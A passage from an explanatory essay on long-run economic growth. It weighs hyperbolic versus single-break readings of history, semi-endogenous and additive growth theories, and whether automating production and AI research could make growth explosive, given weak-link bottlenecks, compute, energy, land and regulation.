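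The people who made these estimates acknowledged the limits of their work. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the usual source, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The ecologist Edward Deevey, whose figures Kremer used for dates before 10,000 BC, later called his treatment of the subject "not very professional".

Estimates of ancient GWP are even less certain, since they also require a guess about income. The economic historian Brad De Long calculated income per person from the rate of population growth, so his output series is largely derived from population data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. This matches Kremer's result but is hardly independent evidence for it, because De Long took most of his population figures from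 Kremer.

### A long acceleration or one break?

The most thorough criticism of the hyperbolic reading is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a single break explains the data at least as well.

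He also shows that fitting one equation to all of history can't distinguish a break from a long acceleration. Suppose growth was zero until 1700 and has been 2% a year ever since. A researcher who fits Roodman's equation to that history will find B well above zero, because the economy was larger in the period when it grew faster. Yet the growth rate changed only once, and nothing would make it rise again.

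Data from before the break would be a better test because the two readings predict different patterns there. Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimates that B is between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. When he gives more weight to longer periods, B comes out above zero, but mainly because of one estimate of very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

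Archaeologists have a newer method that doesn't rely on the old guesses. They radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and other remains, and use the number from each period as a rough guide to how many people were alive. In many of the regional studies that Garfinkel examined, population surged, often around the start of intensive farming, then levelled off or fell. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found long-run growth of about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, in foraging and farming societies alike. That looks like exponential growth, and it is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's account, in which farming societies grew hundreds of times as fast as hunting societies. But remains decay, and people leave different remains when they change how they live, so the method may be unreliable in the periods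 that matter most.

Garfinkel's last objection is to Kremer's explanation. Farming societies grew partly by clearing land, spreading existing crops and keeping more animals, none of which requires many new ideas. Industrial economies also differ from farming ones in much more than size, since they use fossil fuels and have mass education and organised research. Taken to an extreme, Kremer's theory implies that eight billion hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BC would soon have been inventing things about as fast as people do now.

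The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show much, but still thinks continuous acceleration is the better starting assumption. It needs fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes, and it fits the better-recorded centuries since 1500, when growth rose over a long period instead of jumping to a new level. He also argued that farming and industrial societies differ in many ways, which makes a sudden break less likely unless something made all those features change together. Garfinkel answered that one change may have set off the others, and that a break could easily take a few centuries to spread around the world. Part of the growth after 1500 also came from the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

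Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But growth accelerates and eventually reaches infinity if B is above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His range for B before 1700 rules out 1, but it includes 0 and comes close to Roodman's estimate, so it doesn't settle whether B was above 0, which is the question Roodman considers important.

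Roodman also accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and Garfinkel thinks a single break and a noisy hyperbola are about equally plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Garfinkel's case against a reliable hyperbolic law is strong, but his case for a single break is weaker because it relies on the same poor data and on historians' accounts that disagree.

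### Why 2047 is probably too early

The hyperbola may be a poor guide to this century even if it describes the past well. Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, took the 2047 projection seriously at first but came to distrust it.

His main reason is that the loop no longer works as it did. The model makes sense if more output leads to more people, who produce more ideas. But since about 1880, people in the leading economies have had fewer children as they have become richer. Davidson thinks advanced AI could restore the loop if societies could use extra output to create more artificial researchers. In that case, Roodman's model might indicate how growth would behave afterwards, but it can't predict when such AI will arrive.

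His other reason applies even if we ignore causes and look only at the trend. Roodman's model predicts the growth rate from the size of the economy, without using recent growth rates. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7%, while actual growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years. With B at 0.55, the formula for the date of infinity gives about 2046 if growth in 2020 is 7%, which is close to Roodman's date. It gives about 2072 if growth is 3.5%, and about 2111 if growth is 2%, the recent rate in the most advanced economies.

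Davidson made similar corrections to the full model and estimated when growth would reach 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. The original model's median date was 2043. Starting from 3.5% growth moved it to about 2075, and starting from 2% moved it to about 2110 or later. He doesn't claim the corrected dates are right, because recent growth may have been unusually slow. But anyone who had used the original model over the past few decades would have had to keep postponing the forecast.

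### What better data could settle

Better archaeological data could show whether growth was already accelerating before industrialization. The best test would compare average growth over two long periods after the spread of farming, because wars and plagues affect the average less over thousands of years. At present the result depends on the population in AD 1, which Kremer puts at 170 million. The table shows how the result changes if the true number was a third lower or 50% higher, with his estimates of 5 million for 5000 BC and 425 million for 1500 left unchanged.

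| Population in AD 1 | Growth a year, 5000 BC to AD 1 | Growth a year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.062% | 0.088% |
| 170 million | 0.071% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.079% | 0.034% |

Growth sped up if we use the lowest figure and fell by more than half if we use the highest. It slowed slightly on Kremer's figure, even though the average population was about nine times as large in the second period. With B at 0.55, growth should have been more than three times as fast. The Black Death and the Mongol invasions explain some of the shortfall, but the population estimates could easily be wrong by this much.

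If archaeologists could estimate the population in AD 1 to within about 10%, and the early figures almost as precisely, they could probably rule out either steady growth or a strong long-run acceleration. That would settle the argument about Kremer's theory, but it would do much less to settle the one about future growth. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump is probably above 50%.

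## Why has growth in the richest countries stayed steady or slowed?

GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income almost twentyfold. The economist Charles Jones points out in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) that none of the major new technologies of that period, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor, made growth permanently faster.

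Some of those technologies improved very quickly. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the 2010s, a continuously compounded rate of 35% a year. Fifty years at that rate would multiply the number by 33 million, while fifty years of 2% growth multiplies income by 2.7. Some of the gap arises because statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, and people spend less on goods that become cheap and move on to newer ones.

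TFP growth in American private business slowed from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% a year between 2003 and 2022. So we need to explain both why growth stopped accelerating and why it may now be slowing.

### More output stopped producing more people

Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Women in high-income countries now have 1.7 children on average, but a population needs just over two to avoid shrinking.

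In the popular version of this argument, the economy's doubling time was shrinking towards zero, with a singularity due in the early twenty-first century, until falling birth rates ended the trend in about 1960. Industrial societies used their extra output to make machines instead of supporting more people, and a tractor can replace farmhands but can't invent things as additional people could.

The graph behind this version plots doubling times against years before 2020, on logarithmic scales. The choice of 2020 matters, because if the zero point is 2050 or 2100, the latest data bunch together and a single straight line fits nearly all of them. But the break also appears in a plot of doubling times against the size of the economy, which requires no choice of date.

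Falling birth rates do not fully explain why growth in the richest countries failed to accelerate. The number of researchers kept rising quickly, because these countries sent more people to university and spent more on research. If each researcher had stayed as productive as before, growth should still have accelerated.

### Why growth needs ever more researchers

"Semi-endogenous" growth theory tries to fill that gap. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the same point as Kremer, that any number of people can use an idea at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not on ideas per person. New ideas come from researchers:

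growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the level of technology makes each researcher an eighth as productive.

Growth can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so

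long-run growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R / β

With the same values, research effort has to grow by 4.5% a year to keep technology growing by 1.5%. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would still improve, but each doubling would take eight times as long as the one before. In the growth equation from the first section, r would then be 1 − β, or −2, and a singularity requires r above 1.

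The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) compares 1.61% annual growth from new ideas with 4.2% annual growth in the number of researchers. On those figures, 1% more researchers eventually raises income by about 0.38%, so a population growing by 1% a year would support income growth of only about 0.38% a year.

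Growth has been much faster than that because other sources have added to it. The table gives Jones's rough breakdown of American growth since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of resources going to research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
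| Total | 2.0 |

Of the sources of growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely, and it is slowing. American investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, and that share has to level off eventually. Years of schooling have nearly stopped rising. In 1960, 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, and by 2010 the figure was 60%. Opening these professions to everyone else raised output, but it stops adding to growth once the barriers are gone.

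Jones also sees reasons for optimism. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and both are joining the search for ideas. Women made up only 12% of American inventors in 2020, so many talented people are probably still missing from research.

The theory is better at explaining why growth might slow than why it was so steady. Several temporary sources of growth, each rising and fading at its own pace, would have had to add up to about 2% a year for 150 years.

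### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the American Economic Review in 2020) tests whether β is above 0. It defines research productivity as the percentage growth that researchers achieve, divided by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the earnings of college-educated men. If spending triples while those earnings double, research effort has risen by half.

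If β were 0, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth. The table shows results from the 2017 version, which uses seed research for corn and clinical trial counts for disease.

| | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
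| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. In the chip industry, it fell by a factor of between 8 and 26 under other ways of counting research. It also fell in most of the companies studied. But in cotton it rose slightly when the count included research on protecting crops, and in cancer it rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

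For a given amount of improvement, research productivity fell less in chips than in any other field. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy, so doubling the density of a chip makes researchers about 13% less productive, while doubling TFP makes them about 90% less productive. Because better chips were useful almost everywhere, companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers.

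The figures for the whole economy are rougher because they include spending on music, books and films as research and leave out inventors who worked outside formal research programmes. Such inventors probably mattered more in the 1930s. Companies may also have become less productive at research because more of their research is aimed at defending their market position.

A deeper objection is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. *Equitable Growth's Must-Read* points out that doubling a chip's density now adds tens of millions of times as much as the first doubling did in the early 1970s, so the need for more people is hardly surprising. By 2014 each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971.

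Bloom and colleagues anticipated this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for explaining steady 2% growth, but their evidence doesn't show that researchers have become worse at inventing things.

### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity has never grown exponentially. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% by 1987, when TFP had doubled, and 0.9% by 2019. On this view, the growth rate has fallen because a constant amount is added each year to a growing total.

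Output per hour can still rise by larger and larger amounts, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, but its percentage growth falls towards zero.

A straight line and a slow exponential look almost identical over a few decades, so Philippon fitted both to data from 1947–1983 and tested how well they predicted 1984–2019. The straight line came close to the actual figures, and the exponential overshot. He then made repeated ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, letting the estimated trend change over time. The straight-line, or additive, model was more accurate in every country.

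In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the exponential and additive models more formally. They started by giving the exponential model 90% of the weight, then shifted weight towards whichever model had better predicted productivity ten years ahead. The additive model's weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%. Its ten-year forecasts also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. The result for China was ambiguous.

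This is good evidence against a constant growth rate since the Second World War. It is weaker evidence for a general law of additive growth, because the test compares only two models, and the researchers accept that they could not reject a model that curves upwards more gently. A semi-endogenous model would also predict a slowdown if research effort grew more slowly. Growth in research employment in the United States fell from 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1% a year between 2002 and 2014.

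Philippon finds that the yearly additions more than tripled in the United States around 1930, as the country widely adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine. In Britain they rose in about 1650 and again in about 1830. He suggests that growth is linear within each technological era and steepens when a new one begins, which has a 0.5% to 1% chance of happening in any year. But his model doesn't explain what causes these breaks, and most of the acceleration in his data comes from them.

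Nor does additive growth explain why so many more researchers have not produced larger yearly gains. Both papers acknowledge that this puzzle remains.

### Did the great inventions come only once?

The economist Robert Gordon offers a more concrete explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, American homes gained electric light, running water, indoor toilets and central heating. Cars replaced horses, and jets made long-distance travel many times faster. Most of these changes can happen only once, and airliners fly no faster today than they did around 1960.

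Gordon thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life than earlier inventions did. He treats the revival of American productivity growth between 1996 and 2004 as temporary. He also expects an ageing population, weak progress in education, rising inequality and government debt to hold back growth in most people's incomes.

His Northwestern University colleague Joel Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, replies that there is no technological reason for growth in welfare to slow. He argues that past inventions are a poor guide to what people with better scientific knowledge can invent. Water power, for example, improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then quickly in the eighteenth century once engineers used careful experiments and mathematics. Mokyr worries more about institutions than about running out of ideas.

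He also thinks productivity figures miss much of today's progress. GDP was designed for "a wheat-and-steel economy", but services now make up 70–80% of output in rich countries, and improvements in services such as medical diagnosis or online shopping are hard to measure.

But if poor measurement were the main cause of the slowdown, the slowdown should be mildest in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure. Charles Jones shows that TFP growth in American manufacturing fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, a much sharper fall than in private business as a whole.

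Mokyr also calls it inconsistent to fear both that machines will replace workers and that productivity will stagnate, but both could happen if machines displace workers in a few industries while productivity barely rises in the rest. Gordon has good evidence about how large the effects of past inventions were, but he can't infer from it what remains to be discovered.

### What would happen if the number of researchers jumped?

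Suppose the effective number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, because many more people entered research or machines began doing the work. The table compares the predictions of two of these theories. The semi-endogenous columns use the figures above, with λ = 1 and research effort growing by 4.2% a year after the jump. The additive columns start from TFP in 2019 and assume that ten times as many researchers add ten times as much to it each year.

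| Years after the jump | Semi-endogenous growth, a year | Level compared with no jump | Additive growth, a year | Level compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.0 times | 8.9% | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.7 times | 4.7% | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 2.6% | 2.0 times | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 1.8% | 2.3 times | 1.6% | 3.8 times |

In both cases growth surges and then fades. The semi-endogenous economy ends up about 2.4 times as rich as it would have been, and its growth returns to 1.6% a year. The initial surge is smaller if researchers duplicate much of each other's work. With λ at 0.75, for example, a tenfold increase in researchers raises growth only 5.6-fold at first.

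The additive forecast is much less certain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the yearly additions to productivity have hardly changed, so a further tenfold rise might also have little effect. But if that tenfold rise started a new technological era, the additions could become permanently larger, as they did around 1930.

Gordon's argument implies that extra researchers would produce the remaining inventions sooner, but that most of these inventions would matter less than electricity or running water. If Mokyr is right, many important discoveries are still within reach, though GDP might record only part of their value.

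A single jump in the number of researchers wouldn't restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas. For growth to keep accelerating, that number would have to keep rising fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

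## Could AI make growth accelerate again?

AI might restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, a society could use extra output to build more machines, which would then produce more output and ideas. In the leading models, such a loop would speed up growth. Economists disagree mainly about how soon machines could take over enough tasks to complete the loop.

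### Machines that make machines

A bakery that doubles its ovens but not its bakers won't bake twice as much bread. In the economy as a whole, about two-thirds of income goes to workers, and a standard formula implies that doubling all the machines and buildings would raise output by only about 26%. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines would double output:

output = A × K

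Here K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output in new capital, they add s × A × K to the stock each year. Both the stock and output therefore grow at the rate s × A, as in Trammell's example of robots that build robots.

If s and A are constant, growth is exponential, not hyperbolic. But a shortage of workers no longer limits it. Any lasting improvement in A raises the growth rate, and if A keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating.

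Machines also wear out, so the table subtracts 5% a year from s × A.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (A) | Growth if people invest 20% of output | Growth if they invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 35% | 95% |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Today's capital is worth roughly 2.5 years of output, so A is about 0.4, and people invest about a fifth of what they produce. A fully automated economy with the same A and investment rate would grow by 3% a year. To reach 30%, its machines would have to be far more productive, or people would have to invest much more. More productive machines are plausible, because much of today's capital is housing, roads and offices. A robot that cost $50,000 and did $50,000 worth of work a year would have an A of 1.

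Trammell and Korinek reviewed the models economists use to study this question. They found that fully automating production would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

### Machines that do research

Automating research might not be enough to make growth accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling the level of technology doubles how much research those computers can do. If Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy is right, doubling technology also makes each further percentage gain about ten times as hard to achieve, so growth would fall to about a fifth of its earlier rate. By their estimate for computer chips, further gains become only 15% harder, so growth would rise by about 74%.

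If machines do all the production as well, the number of machines available for research keeps rising. The growing difficulty of finding ideas can then delay the acceleration but can't prevent it. Suppose 1% more machines eventually raises A by some fixed percentage, however small. Since the stock of machines grows at the rate s × A, A grows at a rate proportional to A. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

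Many people in AI expect a narrower loop to come first, in which AI speeds up only AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this version of Good's intelligence explosion and points out that earlier technologies also had feedback loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. None of those loops made the whole economy's growth accelerate, so a loop must also be strong enough to have that effect.

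Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. These odds are judgements, and they concern AI progress, not GDP growth.

### How several weak loops can make a strong one

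*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in an "innovation network". Each field has its own research, degree of automation and rate at which ideas get harder to find. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive (the technological loop), and higher output pays for more research (the economic loop). Growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential rather than 30% a year, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

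A simplified example with two fields, software and chips, shows how the condition works. The computing power available to AI researchers rises with both. Suppose it rises by 1%:

- AI does all the software research, so software research effort also rises by 1%. Suppose that eventually makes software 0.8% better.
- AI does 5% of chip research, so effort there rises by 0.05%. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, 1% more effort eventually makes chips about 5% better, so chips improve by 0.25%.

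The first 1% has produced another 1.05%, which produces slightly more again, and progress accelerates. Without the chips, each round would be only 0.8 times as large as the last. The rounds would add up to about 5% and then fade. The general condition for this example is that

sum over fields of (share of research automated × improvement from 1% more research) > 1

A small change in one number can flip the result. If 1% more effort improved software by 0.7% instead of 0.8%, the total would be 0.95 and the process would fade. Even with a total just above 1, the explosion wouldn't necessarily be quick, since each round is only slightly larger than the one before.

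Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, output reaches a singularity within six years. The six years start only once software research is fully automated, so they don't say when that will happen. The result depends on five things:

- how quickly ideas get harder to find, especially in software;
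- how much of the research AI does in each field;
- how much progress in one field helps the others;
- how much extra output goes into further research;
- how badly the tasks left to people hold everything else back.

### Why infinite software might add only 2%

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines the last of these. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks, called "weak links", in which an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The term is associated with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although the rest of the shuttle worked.

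The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. With two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, output follows

output = 1 / (1/first task + 1/second task)

If people do 100 units of each task, output is 50. If machines then do an infinite amount of the first task, output rises only to 100, because the second task hasn't changed. For other values of σ, making a set of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

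(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s now stands for the share of all spending that goes to those tasks. The table shows the result.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the economy | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
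| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti preferred in March 2026, the gain is less than 1%. They take work that can be done remotely on a computer to be a third of the economy, and automating all of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones treats such work as half of the economy in a later *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article and still gets 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

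These calculations assume that nothing changes in the rest of the economy, so programmers who lose their jobs don't move to other work, and nobody uses the extra output to build machines. They also leave out new inventions, which are the main reason for expecting AI to accelerate growth. Jones and Tonetti offer the calculations only as a warm-up to their full model.

The case for a low σ is fairly good. Most studies find that machines and workers replace each other only imperfectly, and one review suggests an average σ of 0.3. Computers also seem not to replace other inputs easily. The share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on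 them. But AI that can learn many jobs may replace other inputs more easily than earlier computers did.

### How much automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Because the two cost the same at that point, the savings come later, as machines improve faster than people do. If a machine's costs fall by 3.6% a year, a task that cost $100 when the firm switched costs about $48 twenty years later.

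For American private business, they write TFP growth as

baseline improvement + capital's share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement

From 1950 to 2023 this was roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or 1.2% a year. Almost all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people. They estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become such a small part of total costs that further improvement would have added little to growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to economic growth as a whole at around half.

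The estimate depends heavily on answers from ChatGPT. Nobody keeps records of how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in different years. Its answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical result would disappear.

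### Why growth might explode slowly

In the full model, automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and the new ideas improve machines until they can automate more tasks. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the most recent simulations, in slides dated May.

If AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth rises only gradually, and income per person in 2060 is about 15% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.7% a year and reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income is about three times as high as on the old trend. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth more than twice as fast as the actual American average, so 2040 is better read as twenty years after the break from the old trend than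 as a calendar date.

These numbers have changed with each version. In the slower scenario, the gain by 2060 was 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and 13% in the March version. In the March version's faster scenario, growth in 2040 is a little under 10%.

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they eventually do everything, the economy becomes the A × K economy with a rising A, and output becomes infinite. In the March version of the faster scenario, this happens shortly before 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth first accelerates and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at those tasks. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower scenario, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so economists couldn't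 tell which one the economy was on even with decades of good data.

For the in-between case, Jones and Tonetti derive a condition much like that of Davidson and colleagues. They calculate the strength of the feedback, Φ, as approximately

Φ = (yearly improvement in people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

If Φ is above 1, output becomes infinite. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of population. In the March version, Φ is about 2 in the faster scenario and 0.95 in the slower one. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to long-run growth of 19% a year, though growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%. Because the result is so sensitive to small changes in Φ, the model can't establish whether growth would eventually explode. It better supports the claim that, with weak links, acceleration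 would be slow if automation is slow.

### Where the two models differ

In both models, machines can do research, ideas get harder to find, and growth can accelerate without limit. One model reaches a singularity within six years after software research is fully automated, but the other takes about four decades, even if every machine improves as fast as computers do.

Weak links explain part of the gap. If AI did all software research but never more than 5% of the work elsewhere, people would still do the other 95%, and those weak links would prevent a singularity. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads fast enough, so the crucial assumption is how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. The table starts from the 81% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for 2023 and shows how long it would take to reach 99% at various constant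 rates.

| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Years to go from 81% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 172 |
| 4.2% (computer industry since 1987) | 69 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 4 |

The rate rises over time in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, so they reach that point sooner than the first two rows suggest. But Jones and Tonetti take their starting rates from history, while Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once AI has already taken over a whole field of research.

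### Is the history of automation a good guide?

Several critics think Jones and Tonetti assumed their conclusion by choosing slow rates. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) uses their January draft to illustrate the disagreement between economists, who see bottlenecks as a serious constraint, and AI researchers, who expect large effects within decades or even years.

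In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots with roughly human ability at general work may arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can transfer what it learns from one task to another. Once machines can do all the work that production needs, human labour is no longer a weak link, and its elasticity no longer matters.

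This is a good objection to treating 1.7% as a forecast. Earlier machines needed a new invention for each task they took over. A system that could learn most jobs would not, and neither of Jones's scenarios includes such a system. But the evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker than the evidence for rapid progress on computer-based tasks. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from benchmarks, such as the length of task that AI can complete, and expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the early American contests. But those cars began with much less capable software than today's, so their history may also be a poor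 guide.

How quickly AI spreads may depend on whether learning one task helps with another. *Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which each task produces data, and a machine's productivity at a task depends on all the data relevant to it. The economy has a "core", where tasks produce plenty of data useful for other core tasks, and a "periphery". Machines take over the core first. Core industries then produce more, which creates more data and improves their machines further. The periphery isn't automated until enough useful data reaches it.

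For example, suppose the core has 100 units of data and the periphery has 10, and that a machine's productivity rises with the square root of its useful data. If core data grow tenfold, core machines become about 3.2 times as productive. If a tenth of core data are useful in the periphery, machines there become 2.3 times as productive. If only a hundredth are useful, they become 1.3 times as productive. People who expect rapid automation of physical work in effect assume that the useful fraction is around a tenth, while people who expect a long delay assume it is around a hundredth.

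### What else could hold growth back?

Even if machines could do every job, they would need chips, energy, land and time, and governments would have to let people use them.

Computing power would probably be the first constraint. AI researchers need it to run experiments, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that limited computing power or data could slow progress in software. Under the formula for weak links, if experiments make up half the cost of research and σ is 0.3, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with no extra computing power would raise research output by only 35%. With σ at 0.75, output would rise eightfold. Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and higher output pays for more chips, but a new chip factory takes years to build, so the first stage of an explosion would depend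 mostly on software.

Energy is a looser limit. The Earth's surface receives several thousand times as much solar energy as people now use. If energy use rose in proportion to output, capturing 1% of that sunlight would allow output to rise about fortyfold, which would take 14 years at 30% growth a year. Greater efficiency would extend this period, while delays in building power stations and grids could keep growth well below 30% from the start. So energy limits don't rule out a period of explosive growth, but they make an infinite one impossible on Earth.

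AI also can't create more land or minerals, as Conversable Economist points out. If landowners receive 5% of income and σ is 0.3, output could rise only 3.6-fold even if everything except land became unlimited, as the last row of the table on weak links shows. But people can learn to get more from the same land, and land would stop growth only if those improvements ran out. World output has grown more than a hundredfold since 1800 on the same planet, and a factory or data centre produces far more per acre than a farm.

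Some experiments take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. A thousand AI scientists can run many trials at once, but they can't find out in one year whether a drug prevents deaths over ten. AI could choose better experiments, simulate some of them and find early signs that predict the later result. This would help most in engineering, where a failed design costs little and the answer comes quickly. In medicine, an accurate simulation needs data about the body that may only come from slow trials. Slow experiments might therefore leave some fields far behind without stopping growth in the production of machines.

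Regulation could also slow growth, such as by limiting the use of AI in licensed professions or delaying permits for power stations and factories. The main reply is that countries compete. If an economy producing 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would produce as much as everyone else combined within twenty years. Other governments would be under pressure to loosen their own rules. But such a country would need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and other governments could restrict their sale. Competition also doesn't always loosen rules. Strict regulation and public opposition held back nuclear power in many rich countries for decades, even though others kept building reactors. Regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it permanently, unless the countries that control the supply of chips agree to act together.

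## Do current data show an approaching singularity?

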